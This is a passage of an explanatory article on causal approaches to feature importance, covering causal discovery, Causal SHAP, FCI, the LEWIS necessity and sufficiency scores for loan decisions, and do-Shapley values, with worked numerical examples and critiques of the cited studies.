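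The arrow PKC → PKA is the only open path between the two proteins in the Sachs graph, and the consensus network has no open path between them. PKC and PKA are associated in Martin and Haufe's simulated cells, so their graph presumably includes this arrow. Without it, every path between the proteins would contain a collider, and PKC's cc-Shapley value would be exactly zero. The slight positive importance that the method preserved may therefore depend on an arrow that these tests don't support. But the tests don't prove that the arrow is absent, because an effect could be too weak for them to detect.

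### How accurately algorithms recover the graph

Researchers usually score an inferred graph by its structural Hamming distance, the number of arrows they would have to add, remove or reverse to turn it into the reference graph. *Causal Discovery with Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that a graph with no arrows has a distance of only 17 from the 17-arrow benchmark.

Recent algorithms hardly improve on that. In *Efficient Causal Structure Learning via Modular Subgraph Integration* (2026), four existing methods had distances of 15 to 18, and at least half the arrows each one found were false. Adding the paper's technique reduced the distances to between 12 and 16. (The figures for one method, GraN-DAG, can't all be right. If it found 53% of the 17 true arrows and 82% of the arrows it drew were false, it drew about 50 arrows and made about 41 errors, but the paper reports 16.) *Differentiable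 Cyclic Causal Discovery Under Unmeasured Confounders* (2025) used a version of the benchmark with 20 arrows. The four methods it tested had distances of 18 to 22, compared with 20 for an empty graph.

These scores may understate the algorithms' accuracy. Some of the apparent errors could be mistakes in the benchmark, and a reversed arrow counts as an error even though the link is real. According to *Scalable Bayesian structure learning of directed acyclic graphs via Laplace approximation* (2026), methods that use observational data and assume normal noise recover the links in this network far better than their directions. But adjustment depends on the directions, as the example of the reversed arrow showed.

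*Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (2021) added data from five interventions one at a time. This moved all the methods it compared closer to the benchmark, but none did particularly well.

Eulig and colleagues also applied their shuffling test to graphs inferred by algorithms. The graphs from NOTEARS and CAM were not significantly better than random, but those from LiNGAM, which belongs to the same family as DirectLiNGAM, passed.

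### Learning the graph before scoring the features

Some methods, such as *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), include causal discovery as a step in calculating importance. *Causal SHAP* starts with the PC algorithm, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. The PC algorithm links every pair of variables, then removes a link whenever the two are independent given some set of the others. It directs the remaining links where it can, mainly by finding colliders, and leaves the rest undirected. A second algorithm, IDA, estimates effects under each graph that remains possible.

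Causal SHAP then calculates Shapley values for a prediction program by setting some features and simulating how the others respond. It multiplies each feature's Shapley value by its share of the total estimated effect on the target, then rescales the results to add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

In the main simulated test, smoking and stress cause lung cancer and also make people drink coffee:

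risk = 2 × smoking + 1.2 × stress + noise

coffee = 2 × smoking + stress + noise

The PC algorithm recovered the graph, and Causal SHAP gave coffee a score of zero. Kernel SHAP, a standard version of SHAP that ignores the causal graph, gave coffee 1.95 and smoking 3.24. In a second simulation, Causal SHAP again gave zero to a feature that was only correlated with the target.

But the extra multiplication distorts the other scores. For example, if a program has learned the risk equation perfectly and a person is one unit above average in both smoking and stress, setting smoking back to its average would lower the prediction by 2, and doing the same for stress would lower it by 1.2. Multiplying each drop by its share of the total effect (2/3.2 = 0.625 and 1.2/3.2 = 0.375) gives 1.25 and 0.45. Rescaling these products to add up to 3.2 gives scores of 2.35 for smoking and 0.85 for stress, which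 exaggerates the stronger cause.

The rescaling can reverse the signs. If the person smokes one unit more than average but has 1.8 units less stress, the contributions are +2 and −2.16, and the prediction is 0.16 below average. The products are +1.25 and −0.81, which add up to +0.44. The method multiplies both products by −0.36 to make them add up to −0.16. Smoking then scores −0.45 and low stress +0.29, as if smoking protected this person and low stress were harmful.

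Ng and colleagues also tested the method on data on irritable bowel syndrome and colorectal cancer. They fed features to a prediction program in order of importance and measured how well it separated patients from others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Causal SHAP scored 0.859 for irritable bowel syndrome and 0.627 for colorectal cancer, compared with 0.855 and 0.626 for Kernel SHAP. These differences are much smaller than the variation between runs. Features can also do well on this test by helping prediction, whether or not they are causes.

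Causal SHAP assumes that there are no hidden common causes. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, drop this assumption. They want to explain an image classifier's output using features that people understand, such as the shape of a bird's wing, and a list of such features will usually be incomplete. They use the FCI algorithm, which extends PC to allow for hidden common causes. FCI marks hidden common causes with double-headed arrows and puts a circle at the end of an arrow where the data don't determine the direction.

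Sani and colleagues simulated images containing bars, circles and triangles. The classifier's output depends only on horizontal and vertical bars, but triangles are more common in images with horizontal bars. The researchers left horizontal bars off the list of features, which made these bars a hidden common cause of the triangles and the output. FCI correctly marked vertical bars as a possible cause of the output and joined triangles to the output with a double-headed arrow.

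It could do so because circles also make triangles more likely. Circles are unrelated to the output but become related to it once we hold triangles fixed, so triangles must be a collider between the two. If triangles affected the output, circles would be associated with it even when we don't hold triangles fixed.

Sani and colleagues applied the method to real classifiers. For one that identifies birds, the features that FCI most consistently marked as possible causes included wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape. For one that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, they were fluid around the lung, collapsed lung tissue and infiltration (a cloudy area in the lung). These are plausible, but nobody edited the images to see whether the output changed. Sani and colleagues do cite a study that made this kind of comparison. It tested skin-cancer software on the same photographs with and without violet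 markings, and found that the markings affected the diagnosis.

FCI identifies possible causes but doesn't measure their importance. A double-headed arrow between the context and the target means no adjustment set is valid. A circle can leave several graphs possible, and an analyst can then calculate the score under each one and report the range, as Loftus and colleagues do for their plots. For PKC, the range would run from zero without the disputed arrow to a slightly positive score with it. Ng and colleagues list combining several possible graphs as future work.

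## Loan decisions: how much a feature matters within a group of applicants

In the breakfast, hospital and protein cases, the analyst observed a feature and set its context. Questions about loans usually require the reverse. We set the feature and only observe the context, a group of applicants such as everyone under 30. A rejected applicant asks whether the bank would have approved the loan if one of their details had been different, and a regulator may ask whether that detail matters more for some applicants than for others.

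*Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) presents LEWIS, a system that answers such questions about a prediction program. LEWIS needs a causal graph and records of the program's inputs and decisions, but no access to the program's internals. It is named after the philosopher David Lewis, who worked on causes and what would have happened without them.

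### Three scores

Let Y be 1 if the program approves a loan and 0 if it rejects the loan. The feature X has a higher value x and a lower value x′, such as good and poor account status. Y_x is the decision an applicant would get if X were set to x. We write the context as K because most of the earlier formulas use S for the variable being set.

- **Necessity**, P(Y_x′ = 0 | X = x, Y = 1, k), is the share of approved applicants with the higher value who would have been turned down with the lower one.
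- **Sufficiency**, P(Y_x = 1 | X = x′, Y = 0, k), is the share of rejected applicants with the lower value who would have got the loan with the higher one.
- **Necessity and sufficiency**, P(Y_x = 1, Y_x′ = 0 | k), is the share of the whole group for whom the feature decides the outcome. We call it the combined score.

In an example from the paper, the bank has rejected an applicant called Maeve. The purpose of the loan has a sufficiency score of 28%, which means there is a 28% chance that the program would have approved the loan if Maeve had wanted the money for furniture.

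A feature can score above zero even if the program never uses it, as long as it affects something the program does use. Galhotra and colleagues mention an online shop whose prices depended on how far customers lived from competing stores. Income was not an input, but the prices still disadvantaged lower-income customers because they tended to live further from those stores.

When a feature has more than two values, LEWIS reports the highest score over all pairs of values. This favours features with many values. Ten values make 45 pairs, and in a small dataset one of those pairs may score high by chance.

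### Why the do-operator can't express the scores

We can use the do-operator to calculate how many applicants would get a loan under each setting, but not whether they would be the same people. Suppose a program approves half of all applicants if everyone has good account status, and half if everyone has poor status. The combined score could be 0, if status makes no difference to anyone, or 0.5, if half the applicants would get a loan only with good status and the other half only with poor status. Even a randomised trial couldn't distinguish these cases, because each applicant has only one status at a time.

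Necessity and sufficiency also start from a decision the program has already made. In the paper's loan graph, we can calculate P(Y = 1 | do(24 months)), the approval rate if everyone repaid over 24 months, by adjusting for gender and age. But the do-operator can't express the approval rate under a 24-month term among applicants the bank has already rejected, because conditioning on rejection after setting the term would select people who are rejected under the new term.

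With a complete structural causal model, we can use Pearl's three-step method to calculate what an applicant's loan decision would have been if a feature had a different value. We use what happened to the applicant to infer the likely values of the noise terms, replace the feature's equation with the value we want to set, and recalculate the decision. However, analysts rarely know all the equations this method requires.

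If X affects none of the other inputs, anyone who can run the loan program can enter both values of X for every applicant and count how many decisions change. This is harder if X does change other inputs, because nobody has seen how a particular applicant's savings, for example, would have responded to a different value of X.

### From counterfactuals to the adjustment formula

LEWIS avoids needing the equations by assuming that the program is monotone, meaning that raising X from x′ to x never costs anyone their loan. To see why this helps, let a be the share of the group who get a loan with either value, b the share who get one only with x, and c the share who get one only with x′. If everyone had x, the approval rate would be a + b. If everyone had x′, it would be a + c. Therefore

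P(Y = 1 | do(x), k) − P(Y = 1 | do(x′), k) = (a + b) − (a + c) = b − c

The combined score is b. Monotonicity means that c = 0, so the score equals the difference between the two approval rates. We can calculate each rate by adjusting for W within the group:

1. P(Y_x = 1 | k) = Σ_w P(Y_x = 1 | k, w) P(w | k), which splits the group by W.
2. = Σ_w P(Y_x = 1 | x, k, w) P(w | k), because W and K together satisfy the backdoor criterion, which makes X unrelated to Y_x among applicants with the same w and k.
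3. = Σ_w P(Y = 1 | x, k, w) P(w | k), because setting X to the value an applicant already has changes nothing.

Subtracting the same expression for x′ gives Proposition 4.2 of the paper:

combined score = Σ_w [P(Y = 1 | x, k, w) − P(Y = 1 | x′, k, w)] P(w | k)

The weights are P(w | k) because the score describes that group rather than all applicants. The backdoor criterion also requires that X not affect any variable in K.

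The other two scores, sufficiency and necessity, average the same differences over the applicants they concern. For sufficiency, we weight the differences by P(w | x′, k) and divide the result by P(Y = 0 | x′, k), the rejection rate among applicants with the lower value. For necessity, we weight them by P(w | x, k) and divide by P(Y = 1 | x, k), the approval rate among applicants with the higher value.

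### Young and older applicants

In this invented bank, older applicants are more likely to have a good credit history, and applicants with a good history are more likely to have good account status. Age has no other influence on status or the decision.

| Credit history | Share of young | Share of older | Have good status | Approved with poor status | Approved with good status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
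| Good | 30% | 80% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Bad | 70% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

Good status raises the approval rate by 0.3 for applicants with a good history and by 0.2 for those with a bad one. If the program is monotone, the combined scores are

young: 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.23

older: 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.28

| | Young | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Observed difference in approval rates | 0.37 | 0.37 |
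| Combined score | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Necessity | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Sufficiency | 0.29 | 0.44 |

Without adjustment, account status seems to matter equally in both groups and more than it really does. Applicants with good status also tend to have a good credit history, which inflates the apparent effect of status, more so among younger applicants. The combined scores are higher for older applicants, but the necessity scores, which apply to approved applicants, are higher for younger ones. Status therefore matters more for older applicants only among those who were rejected.

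Galhotra and colleagues found a similar pattern in German credit data. Raising an account from overdrawn to more than 200 marks was more likely to reverse a rejection for older applicants than for younger ones. Their explanation, which our example also uses, is that older applicants usually have a good credit history as well, whereas the program may still reject a young applicant for lacking one.

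But their finding concerns sufficiency, which also depends on how many people are rejected. If good status added 0.2 to everyone's approval rate, the combined score would be 0.20 in both age groups, but sufficiency would be 0.27 for the young and 0.33 for older applicants. The same caution applies to the paper's results for COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending. Prior and juvenile offences had higher sufficiency scores for Black defendants than for White ones, which Galhotra and colleagues interpret as bias in the software.

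### What remains without monotonicity

If good status causes some applicants to be rejected, c is above zero and the adjusted difference understates the combined score. The score still can't be lower than the difference. It also can't exceed either P(Y = 1 | do(x), k) or P(Y = 0 | do(x′), k), because everyone it counts would get a loan with x and be rejected with x′. Tian and Pearl (2000) derived limits of this kind in *Probabilities of Causation*, and LEWIS extends them to groups.

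For young applicants, the approval rates are 0.52 and 0.29, so the combined score lies between 0.23 and 0.52. For older applicants, the rates are 0.72 and 0.44, so the score lies between 0.28 and 0.56. We can narrow these ranges to 0.23–0.43 and 0.28–0.48 by finding the limits for each credit history separately and then averaging them. The ranges still overlap, so we can no longer tell whether status matters more for young or older applicants. By the same method, necessity among the young lies between 0.41 and 0.73.

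A compromise is to assume that good status causes few applicants to be refused a loan. *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables* (2026) describes a version of monotonicity that a small share of the population can violate. If good status causes at most 5% of each group to be refused, the combined score is at most 0.05 above the adjusted difference, so it is 0.23–0.28 for young applicants and 0.28–0.33 for older ones.

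Monotonicity is an especially strong assumption when chance affects the outcome. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, study systems that remain random even when every cause is fixed. Suppose an applicant has a 60% chance of approval with good status and a 40% chance with poor status, and the two outcomes are independent. Although good status improves the applicant's chances, there is a 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% chance that they would be rejected with good status but approved with poor status. Monotonicity rules this out, so it would require the chance of approval to be 100% with good status or zero with poor status.

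Watson and Beckers assume only that the higher value never lowers anyone's chance. In their medical example, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 21% to 49%. The combined score is 0.28 under monotonicity, between 0.28 and 0.395 under the weaker assumption, and between 0.28 and 0.44 with neither assumption. Most loan programs always give the same decision for the same inputs, but chance can still affect how an applicant's other features respond when one feature changes.

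### Tests on real and synthetic data

Galhotra and colleagues applied LEWIS to four real datasets, covering German loans, American incomes, COMPAS and drug use. They compared its feature rankings with those from SHAP, from shuffling each feature's values, and from LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to similar cases.

The rankings were similar for drug use but differed elsewhere. For the German loans, LEWIS ranked housing higher than SHAP and shuffling did. Galhotra and colleagues say that shuffling misses housing because housing values are so unevenly distributed that shuffling them creates no new cases. For COMPAS, LEWIS ranked juvenile offences above age, while SHAP and shuffling did the opposite. Galhotra and colleagues say this is because SHAP and shuffling pick up a correlation between demographic and other features.

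Nobody knows the right ranking for these datasets, so the LEWIS paper relies on intuition and earlier studies, which can justify very different results. For the income data, it criticises SHAP for ranking age highly because age is correlated with marriage and occupation. For one person in the same data, it approves of LEWIS giving age a large contribution because age affects marital status and occupation.

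The synthetic test is more informative. It used 10,000 records generated from equations based on the German graph. A random forest was trained to predict a credit score, and the true importance scores were calculated with Pearl's three steps. LEWIS's scores were close to the true ones for every feature. SHAP and shuffling gave almost no importance to age and sex, which affect the credit score only through account status and savings. By Janzing and colleagues' argument, that is the right result if the aim is to explain the program rather than the world.

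Galhotra and colleagues then changed the equations so that a higher age sometimes hurt an applicant. They measured violations of monotonicity as P(Y_x = 0 | Y = 1, x′), the share of approved applicants with the lower age who would be rejected with the higher age. As long as this share was below 0.25, the estimated scores were within 5% of the true scores, and the ranking of features stayed correct.

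The formula's error may be larger on other data. In our invented bank, 29% of young applicants would get a loan if all of them had poor status. If good status led the bank to refuse a quarter of those people, c would be about 0.07. The true combined score would then be 0.30, but the formula would still give 0.23.

LEWIS can also recommend changes to rejected applicants by searching for the easiest set of changes whose sufficiency score reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.9 and a current approval rate of 30% among similar applicants, the changes must raise that rate to 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 93%. For all 1,000 rejected applicants tested in the synthetic data, LEWIS found the easiest changes that met the threshold.

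### Borrowed graphs and old loans

The formula's accuracy depends on the graph, and Galhotra and colleagues took most of their graphs from earlier papers on fairness. For the drug data, they assumed that country, age, gender and ethnicity affect everything else. As in the protein case, a single reversed arrow can change which variables an analyst adjusts for. If the user supplies no graph, LEWIS assumes no confounding and uses the observed differences, which would give 0.37 for both age groups in our example.

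LEWIS also assumes that the records represent the population of interest. The German data contain 700 good and 300 bad loans from 1973 to 1975. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), bad loans are heavily oversampled, and the widely used version of the data has severe errors in its category labels. Galhotra and colleagues don't say whether they used the corrected version. The results illustrate the method but are weak evidence about how lenders treat older applicants.

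### When the feature affects its own context

Age is a valid context for account status because account status doesn't change anyone's age. A context may not be valid if the feature affects it. Galhotra and colleagues define an individual's scores using all of that person's other recorded features as the context, so the context for age includes credit history, which age affects.

In the invented bank, the program approves 20% of applicants with a bad history and poor status whatever their age, so the adjustment formula gives age a score of zero for the young applicants in this group. But 80% of older people have a good history, compared with 30% of the young. If age causes this difference, and being older never turns a good history bad, then (0.8 − 0.3)/0.7 = 71% of these young applicants would have had a good history if they had been older. If their status had stayed poor, their approval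 rate would have been 0.71 × 0.5 + 0.29 × 0.2 = 41%.

The formula misses this effect because it compares young and older people who both have a bad history. LEWIS avoids the problem in its recommendations by using only context features that the proposed changes don't affect.

*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) builds on LEWIS and deals with such contexts directly. It uses the full equations where they are available and otherwise calculates the range of scores that the graph and the data allow.

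Their examples are programs that judge photographs of celebrities. To change a concept such as grey hair, they use a causal model to work out how other concepts would change, then generate an edited image. Among people without grey hair whom one program judged young, adding grey hair changed the verdict to old for 58% of men but only 18% of women.

Bjøru and colleagues also considered young women without make-up whom another program had judged unattractive. Adding make-up had a sufficiency score of 0.41 when other concepts could change in response, compared with 0.35 when the concepts were treated as independent. The graph and data allowed scores from 0.40 to 0.44, so treating the concepts as independent gave too low a score if the graph is correct. However, a language model helped choose the directions of the graph's arrows, and the researchers acknowledge that the poor quality of the grey-haired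 images may have influenced the verdicts.

### Learning the graph from a bank's records

In *Counterfactual Explanations of Black-box Machine Learning Models using Causal Discovery*, Takahashi, Shimizu and Tanaka (2024) tested whether LEWIS could work with a graph inferred from data. They simulated 5,000 records from a known graph with eight variables, repeated this 100 times, and compared the estimated combined scores with those from the true graph.

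The results depended on whether the algorithm's assumptions held. With linear relationships and noise that wasn't normally distributed, DirectLiNGAM, the algorithm that Martin and Haufe used, reduced the average error from 0.171 without a graph to 0.003. With normal noise, it increased the error from 0.191 to 0.361. Another algorithm, NOTEARS, had an error of 0.416 with normal noise, although the paper's text describes NOTEARS as consistently accurate. An analyst who learns a graph can therefore have a larger error than one who ignores confounding.

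Telling the algorithms that the target affects none of the features often helped. With normally distributed noise, this reduced the PC algorithm's error to between 0.009 and 0.101, depending on how the researchers directed the links it left undirected. When the relationships were curved and the noise was normal, no method ranked the features well. Takahashi and colleagues suspect that the curves violated monotonicity.

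Takahashi and colleagues then studied 14,018 business customers of Shiga Bank in Japan, using a random forest to predict whether each had a high or low credit rating. They assumed that a company's industry affects its capital, number of employees, sales and balance-sheet total, and used DirectLiNGAM to find the other arrows in the causal graph. Industry had the highest combined score because changing it would change everything else. Capital scored much higher with the graph than without it, which they say agrees with knowledge of the field.

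Again, there was no known answer to check the results against. The inferred arrow from capital to the balance-sheet total partly reflects accounting, since the total includes equity. It is also unclear what setting a company's industry would involve, since a builder that became a software firm would hardly be the same company.

(The formulas that Takahashi and colleagues print for necessity and sufficiency use the approval rate if all applicants had the new value, not only those whose value changes. For the young applicants in our example, they would give 0.54 and 0.36 instead of 0.41 and 0.29. The combined score, which they used in their simulations, is not affected.)

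*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) avoids causal graphs because accurate ones are hard to build. It matches applicants from different demographic groups who have similar merits and checks whether a credit model's explanations for them agree. But deciding which features count as merits still raises the causal question of whether group membership affects them. If group membership affects people's savings, matching on savings hides the part of the group's influence that passes through savings.

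### A credit score that the bank never checked

Even with the right graph, the scores can fail to identify what caused a particular rejection. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that checks credit only for men and rejects everyone else. Alice has bad credit, but the bank rejects her without looking at it.

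The bank rejected Alice because of her gender, but her sufficiency scores for gender and credit are both zero because changing either one alone wouldn't get her the loan. As a man, she would fail the credit check, and as a woman with good credit, she would still be rejected without the bank looking at her credit. The combined scores don't distinguish gender from credit either, since both are 0.5 if half of all applicants are men and half of each sex have good credit.

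Urbaniak and colleagues change one feature while holding other facts about the case fixed. If we hold fixed that Alice did not fail a credit check, she would have got the loan as a man, but better credit would still have made no difference. Their method averages over many choices of which facts to hold fixed. In a version of the example where chance affects the bank's decisions, it ranks gender above credit, but it ranks credit above gender if no facts are held fixed. The method doesn't assume monotonicity, but it requires a fitted causal model that can simulate each applicant's alternatives, whereas LEWIS needs only a graph and past records.

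## Customer retention: sharing out an outcome among features that are all set

The loan scores came from setting one feature and using the others to describe a group of applicants. A company that wants to keep its subscribers could in principle change many things at once, such as its prices, advertising and sales calls. It may want to know how much each contributes to a customer's chance of renewing. This is the last of the four combinations in the first section, in which both the feature and its context are set.

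### Three misleading scores

*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including SHAP co-author Scott Lundberg, uses a simulated subscription business to show what goes wrong when a company reads ordinary importance scores this way. The simulation has 10,000 customers with eight recorded features: discount, ad spend, monthly usage, time since the last upgrade, bugs reported, sales calls, other interactions and the state of the economy. Two unrecorded variables affect renewal: how much the customer needs the product and how many bugs the customer ran into.

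They trained XGBoost, a widely used tree-based prediction program, on the eight features and explained its predictions with SHAP. The three highest importance scores were all misleading.

| Feature | Renewal according to SHAP | True effect | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | Less likely | Slightly more likely | Sales staff give larger discounts to customers who need the product less |
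| Ad spend | More likely | None | Ads go to heavy users and recent upgraders, who renew more anyway |
| Bugs reported | More likely | None | Customers who need the product report more bugs |

The equations show why the discount got the wrong sign. Raising the discount from zero to the maximum of 50% adds only 0.175 to the log odds of renewal, while one extra unit of product need, about one standard deviation, directly adds 1.26.

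None of this matters to a finance department that only wants to forecast revenue, because customers who report bugs do renew more often. Some scores were also causally right. For example, SHAP captured the economy's effect well because the economy is unrelated to the other features.

Sales calls got too little credit. Each call adds 0.035 to the log odds directly, 0.105 by leading to another interaction, and about 0.126 by making the customer feel a greater need for the product. A program that is also given the number of interactions credits the 0.105 to them instead of to sales calls. When Dillon and colleagues retrained it on sales calls alone, the scores agreed better with the true effect.

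### What adjustment could repair

Dillon and colleagues then used a version of double machine learning based on residuals, the differences between actual and predicted values. They predicted ad spend and renewal separately from the other seven features, then regressed the renewal residuals on the ad spend residuals. If ads cause renewals, customers with higher ad spend than predicted should renew more often than predicted. The regression showed no evidence of this (p = 0.85), which is the correct result.

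The repair worked because monthly usage and time since the last upgrade are the only direct causes of ad spend, and the company records both, so the adjustment blocked every backdoor path.

The same method failed for the discount, estimating a large negative effect. The path discount ← product need → renewal stays open because nobody measured product need, and data from more customers wouldn't close it. In such cases, Dillon and colleagues recommend an experiment, or at least partial randomness, such as emailing randomly chosen customers to encourage them to use a new feature.

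Adjustment has also helped outside simulations. *Causal inference and model explainability tools for retail* (2025) reports that double machine learning, adjusting for several confounders, found the correct sign of an effect in real retail data, though this is a much weaker test than finding the correct size.

Dillon and colleagues say that when analysts don't know the graph, adjusting for a doubtful feature is generally safer than not adjusting, because an unnecessary adjustment tends to hide or split real effects, while a missing one tends to produce false ones. This advice is reasonable for mediators and confounders, but it doesn't cover colliders. In the drug case, adjusting for the check-up made a useless drug look helpful.

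### do-Shapley values

Double machine learning estimates the effect of one feature at a time. To divide an outcome among all of them, Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, define the do-Shapley value:

φ_do(X) = Σ_S w(S) · {E[Y | do(X, S)] − E[Y | do(S)]}

The weights are the usual Shapley weights, and do(S) gives every customer this customer's values of the features in S.

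Suppose that sales calls X₁ lead to interactions X₂, which determine a renewal score Y. All three have a mean of zero, and

X₂ = 0.6X₁ + noise, Y = X₂

For a customer with X₁ = X₂ = 1, the four averages are

| Features set to 1 | Average of Y |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| X₁ | 0.6 |
| X₂ | 1 |
| Both | 1 |

φ_do(X₁) = ½ (0.6 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.3

φ_do(X₂) = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0.6) = 0.7

The Shapley share of sales calls is only half of their total effect of 0.6, because they make no difference once someone has fixed the number of interactions. A manager who can change only the number of sales calls should therefore use 0.6, the ordinary effect of setting X₁, rather than the Shapley share.

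Jung and colleagues justify the formula with four axioms:

- **Perfect assignment.** The scores add up to E[Y | do(all features)] − E[Y], which is 1 in the example.
- **Causal irrelevance.** A feature scores zero if setting it never changes the target, whatever else is set. Ad spend and bugs reported would score zero in the simulated business.
- **Causal symmetry.** Two features get equal scores if setting one always has the same effect as setting the other.
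- **Causal approximation.** For any set of features, the sum of their scores approximates the effect of setting them together. The scores minimise the weighted squared error over all sets.

The do-Shapley value is provably the only measure that satisfies all four axioms. The approximation can still be rough, as with the 0.3 used to approximate 0.6. Because the axioms are about setting features, the proof doesn't establish whether an analyst's question is about setting them.

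### Which effects have to be calculable

With n features, the formula contains 2ⁿ averages, or more than a million for 20 features. Each may require a different adjustment set, and some may be impossible to calculate from observational data.

Jung and colleagues give a condition on the graph that guarantees all of them can be calculated. No path made only of double-headed arrows, which stand for hidden common causes, may connect a feature to a variable it directly affects. A computer can check this quickly. The smoking example from the drug case meets the condition because the hidden gene connects smoking to cancer but not to tar.

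If there are no hidden common causes at all, the averages come from the g-formula:

E[Y | do(s)] = Σ E[Y | s, r] × Π P(rᵢ | features earlier in the causal order)

The sum runs over the values r of the unset features, and the product has one factor for each unset feature. If no feature affects another and no hidden cause affects the target, P(r) can replace the product, even if hidden causes connect the features. Partial dependence plots use this calculation.

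Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, found a simpler test. If an analyst can calculate the effect of setting each feature by itself, they can calculate all 2ⁿ averages. With 20 features, the analyst therefore needs 20 checks instead of about a million.

When the ID algorithm can't calculate the effect of setting several features together, it finds a hedge, a group of variables whose hidden common causes make the effect ambiguous. Witter and colleagues prove that the same hedge makes the effect of at least one single feature ambiguous. So if the effect of setting each feature alone can be calculated, the effect of setting several together can be too.

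The retention data fail this test because product need confounds both the discount and monthly usage. The company could leave out these two features and divide the credit among the other six, but it would then learn nothing about whether to offer discounts, which is probably what it most wants to know.

### Three estimators and their tests

Jung and colleagues adapt the three estimators from the job-training case (regression, weighting and the doubly robust combination) to these averages. To avoid calculating all 2ⁿ averages, they draw random orders of the features and average each feature's contribution when it is added to the features before it.

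They tested the estimators on three small graphs with three yes-or-no features and the target

Y = 3V₁ + 0.4V₂ + V₃ + noise

Each test used 100 to 1,000 records and 50 simulated runs. All three estimators did about equally well when the fitted models were good. The doubly robust estimator was the most accurate when the researchers added errors that shrank slowly as the data grew. It also still converged on the right answer when they deliberately misspecified either the outcome model or the weights.

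Jung and colleagues also compared feature rankings with the ranking by true do-Shapley values. The rank correlations were 0.8 to 1.0 for the doubly robust estimates, and −0.28, −0.74 and 0.52 for ordinary Shapley values. The −0.74, from the graph without hidden causes, is hard to explain, because exact ordinary Shapley values calculated from that graph's equations put V₁ well ahead of the other features, as the true do-Shapley values do. When two rankings of three features agree on the first, their correlation is at least 0.5, so some of the gap must come from how the researchers estimated or compared the scores.

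The paper's own version of the retention simulation is even weaker evidence. Unlike in the original, ads do affect renewal. The first variant treats product need as measured, and the second removes it from the renewal equation, so neither includes the hidden confounder that made double machine learning fail. The text reports product need as the most important feature, but in the table bugs reported scores highest, at 0.13 compared with 0.12 for product need, even though its coefficient in the equation is 0.015 and that of product need is 0.9.

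### Skipping redundant calculations

In the sales-call example, setting both features gave the same average as setting X₂ alone, because sales calls (X₁) affect the target only through interactions (X₂). A set of features is irreducible if each member can still affect the target when the others are fixed. Here ∅, {X₁} and {X₂} are irreducible, and {X₁, X₂} reduces to {X₂}.

The size of the reduction depends on the graph. In a chain of 10 features, only 11 of the 1,024 sets are irreducible, but all 1,024 are if every feature affects the target directly. In the simulated business, two of the ten variables, ad spend and bugs reported, don't affect renewal and can be dropped. The other eight all affect it directly, so all 256 of their sets are irreducible.

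Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, use irreducible sets to avoid repeating calculations. They fit one structural causal model to the data and simulate every intervention from it, as in the hospital case. Before each simulation, their algorithm reduces the set and checks whether it has already calculated the answer.

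In random graphs where each possible arrow had a 10% chance of being present, only about 10% of the sets needed a simulation once there were many features. With up to 20 features and somewhat denser graphs, the method was about 10 times as fast as calculating everything afresh, and twice as fast as storing results without reducing the sets. In a test with 100 features and 1,000 random orders, the method took 21 minutes, compared with 26 without any storage. The gain was much smaller there, presumably because random sets of that size seldom reduce to the same one.

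Parafita and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is not doubly robust and is sensitive to mistakes in the graph. They also note that do-Shapley values divide the expected outcome, not the actual one. If a customer's features imply an 80% chance of renewal and the average is 60%, the scores add up to 0.20 even if the customer cancels. Under some assumptions, including that noise is added to the target, the difference between the actual and expected outcomes can be assigned to the noise.

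Witter and colleagues' algorithm finds the irreducible sets directly, starting with the set of all features and working downwards. It then multiplies each distinct average by the combined weight of all the sets that share it, and adds the products. For X₂ in the example, the weights are −½ for ∅, −½ for {X₁} and 1 for {X₂}, so the score is −½ × 0 − ½ × 0.6 + 1 × 1 = 0.7. The result is exact, and the running time grows in proportion to the number of irreducible sets.

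If there are too many sets to calculate, a second algorithm samples them without repeats. In tests on 156 datasets, the number of irreducible sets was often far below 2ⁿ. As the number of calculations approached the number of irreducible sets, the error fell to several orders of magnitude below that of standard methods, and then to the limits of computer arithmetic. The standard methods still had errors after twice as many calculations. But Witter and colleagues inferred the graphs from the data and treated them as correct, so the tests measure how accurately the scores were calculated, not whether they describe the world.

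### Competing methods on the glucose test

Several other Shapley values use a causal graph, and they give clearly different scores in the glucose example, where carbohydrates and diabetes both raise the reading. The table gives the scores for the patient who ate 90 grams of carbohydrates and had a reading of 130. This patient's probability of diabetes is 0.002, compared with 0.15 in the population. The last two columns give the scores for the sales-call example.

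| Method | Carbohydrates | Glucose | Sales calls | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley | −0.088 | −0.060 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | −0.060 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Causal Shapley | −0.189 | +0.041 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | 0 | −0.148 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Intrinsic causal contribution | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

**do-Shapley** gives zero to both medical features, because setting either one leaves the probability of diabetes at 0.15.

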